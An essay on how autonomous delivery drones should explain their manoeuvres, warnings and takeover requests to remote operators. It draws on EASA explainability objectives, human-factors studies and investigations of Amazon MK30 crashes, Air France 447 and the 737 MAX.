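A designer would have to roughly halve the drone's speed to give operators time to approve the braking. Every flight would then take about twice as long, for the sake of a few extra seconds at the occasional unmapped obstacle. It makes more sense to let the drone brake without approval and explain why afterwards.

### Before, during or after the manoeuvre

Under EASA's Objective EXP-15, the applicant should define when an explanation will be available, based on the urgency of the situation, the user's needs and the effect on the operation. EASA suggests informing users before an action that affects how the flight continues. For example, software should inform the crew before lowering an aircraft's undercarriage, because the aircraft will then fly differently and the change could startle them. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation,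 so the explanation can come afterwards.

EASA also notes that the more short-term and tactical the information is, the more it should come before the action. Braking for a crane is both short-term and time-critical, so the two pieces of advice conflict. With 1.5 s available, the explanation has to come after the braking. The operator can still learn the general rule in training that the drone brakes by itself when an obstacle is close.

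The detour is different because the drone is hovering and the operator has a decision to make. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) makes a similar distinction: an explanation before a human decision has to help the person choose a course of action, but while a system is acting by itself, the person needs only the critical information that shows it is working correctly. The crane event moves from one situation to the other within seconds, so a single message can't serve both well.

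| Time after detection | What the drone does | What the operator receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Reacts, then brakes | A chime and "Braking, obstacle ahead" |
| 3.3 s | Hovers | The reason for the detour, and a countdown |
| 8.3 s | Starts the detour | The route on the map |
| Once past the crane | Rejoins the planned route | "Clear of crane", with the new arrival time and battery forecast |

The chime is useful even though the operator can't influence the braking, because it gives them 3.3 s to find the right drone on the screen before the countdown starts. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for calculating when to send this kind of preparatory notification and in what form, and illustrates it with people and robots delivering goods together. At the crane, the notification adds no delay because the drone has to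 brake anyway.

Objective EXP-16 requires that users be able to request an explanation, or more detail, when they need it. During a five-second hover, reading the extra detail could leave them less time to respond. EASA mentions a user who puts the system on hold before it acts and then asks for an explanation. A "more" button at the crane could do both, stopping the countdown and showing the detail. The drone would then hover until the operator replied or the battery forced it to move.

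### Is five seconds enough?

The closest measured response time comes from remote pilots using ACAS Xu, who took 17 s on average, including a call to air traffic control. But those pilots were already watching the traffic around one aircraft, whereas the crane operator may be looking at another drone.

Designers often assume that people respond within 5 s, as with TCAS II. Kline, Katole and colleagues (2025) make this assumption about a drone operator in *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring*. Their software monitors a herd through the drone's camera and alerts the operator when the animals become nervous. The researchers applied it to recordings of seven missions. In the four missions where the animals fled, the first alert would have come 22 to 91 s before they fled. The researchers then simulated an operator who responds within 5 s, which they describe as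 "optimistic but realistic". They didn't measure any operator's response.

In all four missions, an operator who took 17 s to respond would still have done so before the animals fled. At the crane, the same operator would be too late, because even the chime at detection would give them only 8.3 s before the drone started the detour.

The operator also needs about 10 s to read the full crane message, and may want to check the camera. Five seconds might be enough for someone who is already watching this drone and gets a much shorter message. For an operator with several drones, 15 s would be a more reasonable starting point, which the designer should test with operators.

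Hovering longer would use little battery in this example. The detour and the 5 s hover together use 3 percentage points of charge, so another 10 s would use roughly 1 point if hovering drains the battery about as fast as flying. The drone would arrive with about 24%, still above the 20% minimum.

### When an explanation is worth the delay

Explanations can also do harm. *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) describes each explanation by its content, its effect and its cost, which includes the delay before the system acts and the risk that the human makes a bad judgement. The method estimates whether an explanation would improve the overall result and provides one only if it would. A related paper, *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020), applies the idea to a news website that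 may come under attack.

For the crane, a simplified version of this calculation could be:

value of explaining = p × c × H − (1 − p) × r × D − W

- *p* is the chance that the detour is wrong.
- *c* is how much the explanation raises the operator's chance of rejecting a wrong detour.
- *H* is the harm if the drone flies a wrong detour.
- *r* is how much the explanation raises the chance of rejecting a good detour.
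- *D* is the cost of rejecting a good detour.
- *W* is the cost of the extra waiting time.

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a wrong detour, 50 for an unnecessary rejection and 2 for the extra wait, and that the explanation makes operators 2 percentage points more likely to reject a good detour.

| Situation | Chance the detour is wrong | Change in the chance of catching it | Value of explaining |
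|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful explanation, less reliable drone | 2% | +30 percentage points | +3.0 |
| Helpful explanation, more reliable drone | 0.5% | +30 percentage points | −1.5 |
| Explanation that makes a mistake more convincing | 2% | −10 percentage points | −5.0 |

With the more reliable drone, the explanation isn't worth an extra wait. But if the drone has to hover anyway, the explanation adds no wait and its value rises to about +0.5, so it is worth showing.

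The hardest number to estimate is *c*, because it depends on how people react. It can be negative if the operator accepts a mistake because the explanation sounds plausible. Designers can't work it out from the drone's software, so they need studies with people.

### Short explanations against detailed ones

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) provide some of the most relevant evidence in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*. They used DroneResponse, the emergency-response system with which the man-overboard case was developed.

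In an early design, a box of details opened whenever a drone changed its behaviour. The researchers showed recordings to 26 students in a drone software course, and 83% couldn't understand or check all the events that occurred at the same time. The researchers then put a short label next to each drone on the map, giving the event and the drone's response, such as detecting mist and flying lower and slower. The box now included frames from the drone's camera and opened only when the drone had low confidence in its decision. Otherwise, a coloured border marked the drone that was acting.

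They tested the new design with five recorded missions of about 90 s each:

| Video | What the drones reported | Were the reports correct? |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | A person on the ground, whom the drone started to track | No, it was an object |
| V2 | Mist | Yes |
| V3 | Mist and a person, with short explanations | There was a person but no mist |
| V4 | Mist and a person, with detailed explanations | Only one report was correct |
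| V5 | A new route for one drone, and a mechanical failure on another | Yes |

The researchers analysed responses from 78 crowd workers without drone experience, who each watched one video. (This count doesn't match the paper's other figures, since 109 workers passed the screening and the researchers discarded 34, which leaves 75.) Seven people with one to five years of drone experience watched all five videos. After a drone explained its behaviour, the video froze and the viewers described what was going on.

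Everyone who watched V2, which showed a single correct event, understood what the drone was doing and why. When two events happened at once, 64% of the crowd workers given short explanations understood both, compared with 48% of those given detailed ones. Only 25% of those given detailed explanations noticed that a drone had switched from searching to tracking.

This is modest evidence for short explanations. Each of the five videos averaged about 16 of the 78 workers, so a difference of 16 percentage points is only a few people, and the researchers report no significance test for it. But the result fits the experience with the students, and six of the seven experts also noticed both drones' actions with the short version.

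The viewers' ratings of their own workload were a poor guide to which version worked better. The median rating was 86 with short explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones, although fewer people understood the detailed explanations.

Time pressure was the most common complaint, with 22 comments that things were happening too fast. All but three came from the videos with two simultaneous events.

### The false detection that most experts accepted

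In V1, five of the seven experts believed that the drone had found a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports and overlook evidence against it. The crowd workers answered only 23% of the questions about the mission correctly in V1, compared with 62.5% in V2, where the drone was right.

In V1, 81% of the crowd workers tried to check the drone's report by looking at the camera video, or mentioned wanting to. But ten of the 15 complaints about objects being hard to recognise in the video also came from V1. Some viewers may have accepted the report because they couldn't see well enough to dispute it, rather than because they trusted the drone too much. A sharper or larger picture might solve that problem, which warning operators about automation bias would not.

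Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that the explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment can't establish this, because every video included an explanation. They would have needed a comparison group that saw the same false detection without one. The result shows that an explanation and a live video together aren't enough to protect experienced people from a false detection.

If operators get supporting evidence only when the drone is unsure, they have the least evidence when it is confidently wrong. In V3, the drones were highly confident, so their false report of mist came without a detailed explanation, and only two of the seven experts noticed the error.

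For low-confidence decisions, the researchers recommend directing the operator to the evidence. They expect this to work better than displaying a confidence score but haven't tested it. At the crane, the drone could show the camera picture with the supposed boom outlined. An operator can recognise glare in a picture but can't check a score like "93% confident". Given the result in V3, the drone should show the picture before every detour around an unmapped obstacle, even when its confidence is high.

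The study has other limits. The viewers watched recordings, so they couldn't zoom in, ask for more detail or intervene, and they never faced more than two events at once. DroneResponse also didn't yet have full automatic rerouting, so the researchers mocked it up in the interface. The study's evidence is therefore weakest for rerouting, the manoeuvre most like the crane detour.

### Four items on the screen

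On average, participants could correctly report four details about the drones' behaviour and surroundings. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore advise designers to limit explanations to four critical pieces of information.

This is a useful rule of thumb, but four isn't a fixed limit on what people can read. The number comes from what viewers could report from a fast-moving video, whereas an operator at the crane can look at the message again. Four items for each of two drones would probably still be more than an operator can take in, because viewers could report about four details in total, however many events occurred.

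The crane message can fit within the limit:

1. "Crane ahead, not on map."
2. "Going right, over river."
3. "Left crosses people (map)."
4. A "reject" button with a countdown.

The text has 13 words and takes about 3 s to read. The extra flight time and the battery forecast go behind the "more" button because neither is close to a limit. A forecast close to the 20% minimum should replace "over river", which the map already shows. The 120 m ceiling could appear as a line on the height display, for operators who wonder why the drone doesn't climb.

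Contrastive explanations, which say why an agent did one thing instead of another, also help keep messages short. In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff found that for software agents that choose actions based on beliefs, goals and plans, these explanations were significantly shorter than explanations of why the agent did that thing at all. At the crane, both detours avoid the boom, so an explanation of why the drone chose the right-hand one can leave the boom out. The message needs to mention the crane only because the operator may not know it is there.

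### Who gets more detail

Under EASA's Objective EXP-13, the applicant should define how much detail an explanation contains, which EASA calls its level of abstraction, based on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system. EASA expects novices to need more detail than experienced users, and everyone to need concise explanations when time is short. It also expects users who trust the system to accept less detail.

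These factors can conflict. A flight coordinator with five hours' experience may need more explanation than a veteran, but during the hover both have the same few seconds to take it in. The novice's extra detail therefore belongs in training, in practice flights and behind the "more" button. During quiet parts of the flight, the display could also explain earlier manoeuvres to novices more fully.

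Urgency and the possible consequences are better grounds for deciding how much detail to show than the operator's trust in the drone. Operators who trust the drone are the most likely to accept a false detection, and leaving out detail makes them even less likely to notice it.

Objective EXP-14 applies if the level of detail is adjustable, in which case users should be able to customise it. EASA describes three ways to set it:

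- The designer sets a default.
- Users choose a level in advance to suit their needs and experience.
- The system adapts the level to the situation, within limits set by the designer.

For drones, a default level of detail with some automatic adaptation seems safest. The display could switch to the four-item version whenever a countdown is running and offer the full comparison afterwards. Operators could choose how much they see about routine events, such as slowing down in mist. They shouldn't be able to hide the source of the information or the deadline for a reply, because they would probably do so when work is quiet and then need them when it gets busy.

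### Several drones at once

An operator who supervises more drones will more often receive several messages at once. If each of ten drones stops at random about once every ten minutes, and the operator needs 15 s to deal with each stop, then during about 20% of stops at least one other drone will stop before the operator has finished with the first.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how many drones one person can follow. Six professional pilots supervised simulated building inspections with up to 15 drones, using a headset that displayed a three-dimensional model of the site. The pilots could supervise five to ten drones and still know what was happening. With more, they mostly waited for something to go wrong and then reacted. The study was exploratory and very small, so the range is only a rough guide. If each drone often needs a decision, the fleet would probably have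 to be smaller.

FleetScape shows full detail only for the drone the pilot has selected and reduces the others to simple markers. An early prototype also zoomed in on the selected drone, turned the view and followed it. Pilots said this made them lose track of the rest of the mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom. For the same reason, an alert about a crane should not take over the screen when nine other drones are flying.

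#### Which message comes first

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend ranking simultaneous explanations by how uncertain the drone's action is and how serious its consequences could be. Explanations of actions that could jeopardise the mission come first. They accept that operators may then miss some of the less important explanations.

Deadlines matter too. Imagine that three drones need attention at the same time:

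| Drone | Chance it is wrong | Harm if it is wrong | Chance × harm | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying over a person in the water | 20% | 100 | 20 | 2 min |
| Hovering at the crane | 5% | 60 | 3 | 5 s |
| Flying lower because of mist | 10% | 5 | 0.5 | No deadline |

If messages are ranked only by uncertainty and consequence, the one from the drone over the water comes first. While the operator reads it, the five seconds at the crane run out, and the drone there flies its detour before the operator has checked it. Ranking only by deadline puts the crane first, although a mistake there would do less harm.

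The designer can avoid this conflict because the deadline at the crane is a design choice. The software could keep the drone hovering, if its battery allows, and start the countdown only when the operator opens the message. The operator could then deal with the more serious case first. The software should rank messages by deadline only when the deadline is physical, such as a battery running out or another aircraft approaching.

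*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes software that advised one operator supervising six simulated drones as they searched for people. The software estimated how each action available to the operator would affect the rest of the mission and displayed the three it ranked highest. Participants performed significantly better with this advice than without it.

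The way the drones in that simulation handled uncertainty could also work for obstacles. If a drone was highly confident that it had found someone, it stopped and waited for the operator. If it was less confident, it looked again from nearby and sent an alert that expired unless its confidence rose. Similarly, if an obstacle detected by a delivery drone might be glare, the drone could look again from a slightly different angle before asking the operator to judge.

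In a study by Barr and colleagues, operators who took longer to deal with a malfunction alert typically found fewer targets. The delay may have caused this, since a stuck drone can't search. But operators who were already struggling may have been slower to deal with alerts, so the finding is weak evidence for always putting malfunctions first.

#### Graded alerts

A ranked list is useful only if the operator looks at it, so the way an alert appears should reflect its importance. The well-clear alerts in DO-365 do this with three levels of increasing urgency. Similarly, in the wildlife system from Kline and colleagues, an indicator turns yellow as the animals become more alert, then turns red with a single chime when they pass the limit. If they stay above it for more than 10 s, a prompt starts to flash. The reading must be above the limit for three consecutive video frames before the system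 raises an alarm, so a momentary misreading doesn't set one off.

For a delivery drone, brief braking for a bird could change only the drone's symbol on the map. A detour that the operator can reject would add a chime and text. The display should flash only when the drone needs human help, such as when it requests a takeover. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's V5, a flashing icon marked a drone that needed manual control, and six of the seven experts noticed the failure and said they would have taken over.

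### Text, map, sound or vibration

Where text appears can matter as much as its wording. Participants in the DroneResponse study had trouble matching a drone on the map with its video and details in the side panel, even though both had the same colour. The short label next to the drone reduced this problem. So at the crane, the reason should appear beside the drone on the map, with the camera picture close by.

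Barr and colleagues had a similar problem with a preliminary version that put alerts from the drones in one tab and advice from the software in another. Operators felt pressed to answer the drones and often missed important advice. The researchers then combined the alerts and advice in a single list with different colours.

Vibration is a newer option for drone operators. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared it with a visual display in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*. Eighteen students and research staff monitored a simulated drone as up to three others flew towards it from about 50 m away. They also monitored a self-driving car in a similar situation. They used screens alone, a vest with 40 small vibrating motors while the screens were off, or both together.

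For the drone, vibrations on the back indicated the horizontal direction of an approaching aircraft. A vibration on the upper chest meant that it was above the drone, and one on the abdomen that it was below. Afterwards, participants rated their own situation awareness and workload:

| Display | Awareness, drone | Awareness, car | Workload, drone | Workload, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 15.98 | 21.28 | 5.44 | 4.74 |
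| Vest only | 21.52 | 23.69 | 5.53 | 4.64 |
| Screens and vest | 21.52 | 25.45 | 5.79 | 4.81 |

Across the two vehicles, participants rated their awareness significantly higher with the vest, either alone or combined with the screens, than with the screens alone. Only the combination was significantly better than the screens for how well participants felt they understood the situation. So vibration seems to help people feel aware of a hazard, but they still want to see it to understand it.

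Wang and colleagues also report that the vest didn't increase workload, but this finding is uncertain because the study had only a 39% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed. The awareness scores are self-ratings. Participants also reported the number, positions and order of the approaching vehicles, but the analysis doesn't cover whether those reports were correct. The ratings are weak evidence that participants were actually more aware, since people in the DroneResponse study confidently accepted a false detection.

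The vest would also be hard to use with several drones. An operator flying ten drones who felt a vibration on the left side of the back would have to know which drone had an obstacle to its left. In early trials, vibrations that swept across the body worked for a single hazard but caused confusion with several, so the researchers used one-second pulses at fixed points.

Each display mode suits a different part of the crane message:

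| Mode | What it can convey well | At the crane |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | That something needs attention | One chime when braking starts |
| Vibration | The direction of a hazard, for one selected drone | Probably unnecessary, because the drone has already stopped |
| Map | Where the drone, the obstacle and the routes are | The boom, both detours and the river |
| Camera picture | Whether the obstacle is real | The boom, outlined |
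| Text | Why the drone chose this route | "Left crosses people (map)" |

The reason for a detour works better as text that stays on the screen until the operator has dealt with it than as speech. Speech would let the operator keep looking at the map, which suits it to a few short, urgent phrases. But an operator can't skim speech, and if two drones stopped at once, the operator would have to hear the first reason in full before the second.

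## Reporting what the drone cannot see and handing over control

If a cable had been hanging across the route instead of a crane's boom, the drone might have flown into it without sending the operator a message. An explanation can include only what the drone detected, and many collisions involve something it missed. The operator therefore needs to know what the sensors can't detect, preferably before the drone reaches such an obstacle.

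### Blind spots and their causes

Wires are hard to detect because they are so thin. If the drone's front camera has a 90° field of view and produces images 1,280 pixels wide, a 1 cm cable 40 m away covers less than a quarter of a pixel. The cable fills a whole pixel only when the drone is about 6 m away, but at 12 m/s the drone needs 21.6 m to stop. Stereo cameras, which calculate distance by matching points between two images, have extra trouble with horizontal wires because every point along the wire looks the same. Lidar, a laser scanner, can miss a wire that lies between two of its pulses. If the pulses are 0.2° apart, the gap at 40 m is 14 cm.

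Glass lets most of a lidar pulse through or reflects it away from the sensor, while a camera picks up the room behind the glass or a reflection of the sky. Low sun turns part of the camera image white, which can hide an obstacle or look like one. In rain and fog, droplets reflect some of the laser light, so the lidar registers objects that aren't there. The droplets also weaken the rest of the pulse, so the lidar misses distant objects.

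Maps also have gaps. In *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025) built a terrain model for small drones from US government elevation data and satellite images. The elevation data have one value every 1 to 10 m, so a narrow ridge between two values can be missing. They also leave out trees and buildings. GPS adds an error of 1 to 3 m, so a drone that relied on a map to stay 9 m from the crane could be only 6 m away.

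ADS-B cannot detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. GAO notes that cameras, acoustic sensors and ground radar can, but some of the companies and experts it consulted warned that extra equipment adds weight.

The software can alert the operator to a blind spot only if the drone's data show signs of it. Glare is detectable this way, but a missed wire leaves data that look exactly like open air, so the operator has to learn about that limit in advance.

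| Blind spot | Can the drone notice it? | What the operator should see |
|---|---|---|
| Thin wires | Usually not | Known lines on the map, and "Thin wires not detected" before a descent or climb near houses |
| Glass | Rarely | Glass-fronted buildings marked on the map, with a wider margin |
| Low sun | Yes, from white areas in the image | "Front camera blinded by sun", with the picture |
| Rain or fog | Usually, from changes in the lidar data | "Fog: view ahead 10 m. Slowed to 7.8 m/s" |
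| Out-of-date map | Only when a sensor contradicts it | The map's date, and a mark where the drone found something new |
| Aircraft that don't broadcast | Not with ADS-B alone | "Broadcasting aircraft only" beside the traffic display |

The note about wires should appear only where wires are likely, or operators will stop reading it.

### How software notices that conditions have changed

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its designers meant it to work in, such as daylight and visibility of at least 30 m. The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with these limits. It covers only conditions that the designers thought of and the drone can measure.

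A second check looks for problems in the sensor data, such as a large white area in the image, few returning lidar pulses or a picture that hasn't changed for half a second. Software can also compare readings from different sensors. If the lidar gives a height of 0 m and GPS gives 60 m, one of them is wrong.

For a trained model, the software can measure how far the current image is from the training images:

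distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here *x* is a list of the image's features, *μ* is their average in the training data, and *Σ* describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. If brightness is the only feature, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, an image with a brightness of 190 has a distance of 4.5. The designer might set the alarm at 3.

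This catches unusual images, but a model can also make mistakes on ordinary ones. An image of a wire against a clear blue sky looks like thousands of training images without a wire. Shade in mountainous areas is also ordinary, but Russell Bernal and colleagues' image model tended to mistake it for water.

A detector normally gives each object it finds a confidence score. Designers can get a second measure of uncertainty by training several detectors and checking how often they disagree.

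### Why a percentage is a poor message

If the sun is shining into the front camera and the screen reads "Obstacle detection 62%", the operator can't tell whether 62% is the chance that an obstacle exists or the chance that the drone would detect one. Either way, the operator can't work out from the number what to do.

The confidence score may also be wrong. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the detections with a score of 90% are real. Neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers, and a detector calibrated in daylight may be poorly calibrated at dusk. Only detected objects have scores, so missing a wire doesn't lower the score on the screen.

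High percentages can mislead too. Amazon's drones make nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. If the software calculated a 99.9% chance that the air above each customer's garden was clear, and that figure was accurate, it would still be wrong about six times a day.

| Message | What the operator can do with it | What is missing |
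|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle detection 62%" | Very little | The cause, the effect and the action |
| "Front camera blinded by sun" | Turn the drone or wait for a cloud | Which obstacles it may now miss |
| The camera picture | Judge whether a reported boom is real | Anything that only the lidar detects |
| "May miss branches ahead" | Slow down, climb or stop | The cause, and so how long it may last |

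The best message combines the second and fourth: "Front camera blinded by sun. May miss branches ahead. Slowed to 5 m/s." The picture should appear beside the message, although it is less useful when rain interferes with the lidar, and it can falsely reassure the operator about wires, which they may not be able to see either. This ranking is based on reasoning, not on a test with operators.

Two EASA objectives cover such warnings. Under EXP-18, the user's training and instructions should include procedures for handling the output of the design-domain and confidence monitors. Under EXP-19, the user should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to take appropriate action.

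A designer who adds an alert for glare also has to write the procedure for it. If nobody can write one, the alert probably shouldn't be on the screen. "In time" means warning the operator before the view ahead shrinks to the drone's stopping distance. Suppose thickening fog shortens the view by 1 m every 5 s. With the same 21.6 m stopping distance, a warning at 30 m of visibility gives the operator 42 s to choose a different route, while a warning at 22 m gives 2 s.

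EXP-19 can help only with conditions that the system recognises as unsafe. For wires and glass, the operator has to rely on EXP-18 or ordinary training.

### What Amazon's drones hit

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has had several crashes that involved missed obstacles or false readings. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated some of them.

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones cut power to their propellers during tests at Pendleton, Oregon, one at 217 ft and the other four minutes later at 183 ft, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). False lidar readings had led the software to register a landing. The NTSB gave the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, according to its finding as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. An earlier model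 had metal prongs that confirmed contact with the ground, but Amazon had removed them, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*.

Accounts differ on whether rain was involved. Claims Journal and DroneDJ (2025), citing Bloomberg's account of NTSB documents, report that the update made rain more likely to confuse the lidar. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. A message such as "Lidar fault: rain" could therefore have given the wrong cause, while "Height sensors disagree" would have been accurate if another sensor had the right height.

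No message could have saved the first drone, because a fall from 217 ft takes about 3.7 s. The software should have compared the heights before cutting the power. A message might have helped with the second drone, since four minutes could have been enough time to keep it on the ground or land it.

In a test at Pendleton in February 2025, Amazon deliberately put a cart in an MK30's delivery area, and an employee flew a second drone above the MK30. According to the NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025), the MK30 detected the second drone and descended, struck the cart and landed. It then climbed again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The message "Descending: drone above" would have explained the descent faithfully, but the operator also needed to know whether the ground below was clear. The NTSB's account doesn't include what the operator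 saw or whether the MK30 had detected the cart.

#### Two drones, one crane

The crane accident happened in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. An Amazon ground crew scanned the area from rooftops at about 6:58 and found nothing in the way. A construction crew raised a mobile crane to about 197 ft between 7:30 and 8:00. Amazon's next scan was due around midday.

At 9:49, an MK30 flew into the crane's boom. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), an independent website's copy of the NTSB's factual report, puts the drone's last recorded position about 150 ft from the crane, on its planned heading and at its planned height of about 200 ft. FLYING gives the MK30's top cruising speed as 73 mph, at which it would have been about 1.4 s from the crane. The weather was clear, with 10 miles of visibility. The report gives no probable cause and doesn't cover whether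 any sensor detected the boom or what the operator saw.

A second MK30 then hit the same crane. According to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), it had left the delivery centre at 9:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first drone's data stopped. The NTSB's narrative doesn't mention whether anyone at Amazon had noticed the loss by then.

For the first drone, a standing message such as "Last obstacle check 6:58" would have been useful, because an operator who knew of building work on the route might have asked for another scan. For the second, the message "Contact lost with drone on this route, cause unknown. Hold departures" would probably have prevented the collision if it had reached someone with the authority to stop the flight. Sending it would not have required an obstacle sensor. This is the MK30 crash in which a better message could most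 clearly have mattered.

*Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, says that Amazon's internal review found no system faults and that the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. If so, the drones were working as designed when they hit the crane in clear weather, and their operators needed to know that this could happen.

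#### Cables above the garden

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone "clipped a thin, overhead internet cable" while climbing away after a delivery in Waco, Texas, Amazon told FOX Business (*Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*). The drone then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which it searches for a clear spot and lands there. The NTSB did not investigate.

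A year later, on 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, and damaged a garage, according to *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* (Javed and Schwartz, 2026). Mint adds that the drone lost a propeller and became tangled in power lines. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that the FAA and the NTSB are both investigating. Their findings may clarify what the drone sensed and what its operator saw.

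The customer at Huntington Woods realised that the drone was under a wire and would hit it as it climbed. A remote operator with a picture of the sky above the drone might have realised this too. Nobody could check 6,000 such pictures a day, but an operator could check the picture from the first delivery to each address and mark any cables on the map for later flights.

In February 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Amazon was still investigating the cause when Ryan reported the crash in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*, so we cannot yet draw a lesson from it.

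### When automation disconnects or acts without saying why

Airline accidents show how people respond when automation hands them a problem without explaining its cause. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, over the Atlantic. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight-control software also switched to a mode without its normal protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

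The cockpit display listed these consequences, but none of the first messages identified the conflicting airspeeds as the cause. The pilots noticed that the speed readings were unreliable but didn't carry out the procedure for that problem. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

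A clearer message might have helped, but the pilots would also have needed a procedure they had practised at high altitude, which is the purpose of EXP-18. The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the software rejected the data, and returned when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. A drone's display could mislead its operator in the same way if an obstacle's mark disappeared because the camera had failed. The mark should stay, with a label such as "last detected 4 s ago".

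The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down, without notifying the pilots, if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing's pilot manuals didn't describe MCAS before the first crash. The plane had two of these sensors, but an alert for disagreement between them worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

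By the time of the second crash, Boeing had published a procedure for pilots. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that MCAS used, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel that does the same job by hand. So knowing the cause isn't enough if the recommended action doesn't work in the aircraft's current state. For the same reason, a drone's software shouldn't recommend climbing after the drone has lost a motor.

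### A takeover request at the crane

A takeover request is a message from the drone asking the operator to take control. It has to cover what failed, the drone's current state, the time left, the safest action, and what the drone will do if nobody answers.

Suppose the drone at the crane loses its left-facing sensor during the hover. The right-hand detour would put the boom on the drone's left, so the drone could no longer measure its 9 m clearance.

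The software first has to cancel the countdown, because the operator's screen still reads "Going right in 5 s" and silence would still count as consent. The designer also has to stop the path planner from choosing another route on its own. With the right-hand route ruled out, the planner might pick the left-hand detour, which would take the drone over people while its sensor is broken.

The drone's safest action here is probably to go back the way it came. It flew that path less than a minute ago without meeting anything, and its front sensor still works once the drone has turned round. If the crane is less than halfway along the route, going back also uses less battery than going on.

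| Part of the request | On the screen |
|---|---|
| What failed | "Left sensor lost, can't measure gap to crane." |
| Current state | "Detour cancelled. Holding 18 m from boom." |
| Time left | A 30 s countdown |
| Safest action | A highlighted "return by same path" button, with "hold" and "take control" beside it |
| If nobody answers | "Returning by same path in 30 s." |

The text has 22 words and takes about 6 s to read. The operator has four things to take in, because the safest action is also what happens if nobody answers. This matches Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's advice.

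The battery limits how long the countdown can be. Hovering uses about 1 percentage point of charge every 9 s, and the forecast for the right-hand detour was 5 points above the 20% minimum. After about 45 s of extra hovering, the drone could no longer reach its destination with 20% charge. A 30 s countdown stays within that limit and is well above the 17 s average from the ACAS Xu simulations. An operator who hears that the crane crew is about to lower the boom can press "hold" to use the rest of the 45 s.

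The message "Take control" makes sense only for an operator with suitable controls and training. Even then, the drone should keep hovering until the operator's first command arrives. The pilots of Air France 447 had to take over at once, but a hovering drone can wait until its operator is ready. The screen should confirm who is steering and display "No protection on left", because the operator may otherwise assume that the drone will still stop before the boom.

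Some failures leave no time to wait for the operator. If the drone loses its position and starts to drift towards the crane's boom, it has to act first and then report, "Position lost. Backing away from crane."

### When the drone refuses a command

Operators also make mistakes. An operator who sees open sky above the crane might order a climb above the altitude limit. The drone should refuse and explain why. Without an explanation, the operator may assume that the radio link has failed and send the command again.

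Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, treat each command as a request. The software interprets a spoken command, gesture or button press, plans a short movement and checks it against four kinds of limits. If the movement would break a spatial limit, the software shortens it step by step until it is safe, and rejects it if no safe version exists. The software keeps checking for danger while the drone moves.

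The four checks lead to different messages, because the operator has to respond differently to each:

| Check | Example of a refusal | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain and obstacles | "Forward refused: boom 18 m ahead" | Look at the camera picture |
| Distance from other drones | "Right refused: drone 4 crossing" | Wait and try again |
| Size and speed of the movement | "Moved 1 m, the limit for one command" | Repeat the command if needed |
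| Confidence | "Command not understood" | Say it again or use the button |

A "Command rejected" message would hide these differences. Repeating a command helps if the drone misheard it but is a bad idea if a boom is in the way. A shortened movement needs a message too. If the operator asks for 1 m and the drone moves only 0.4 m, this looks like a fault unless the screen shows "Stopped at 0.4 m: wall".

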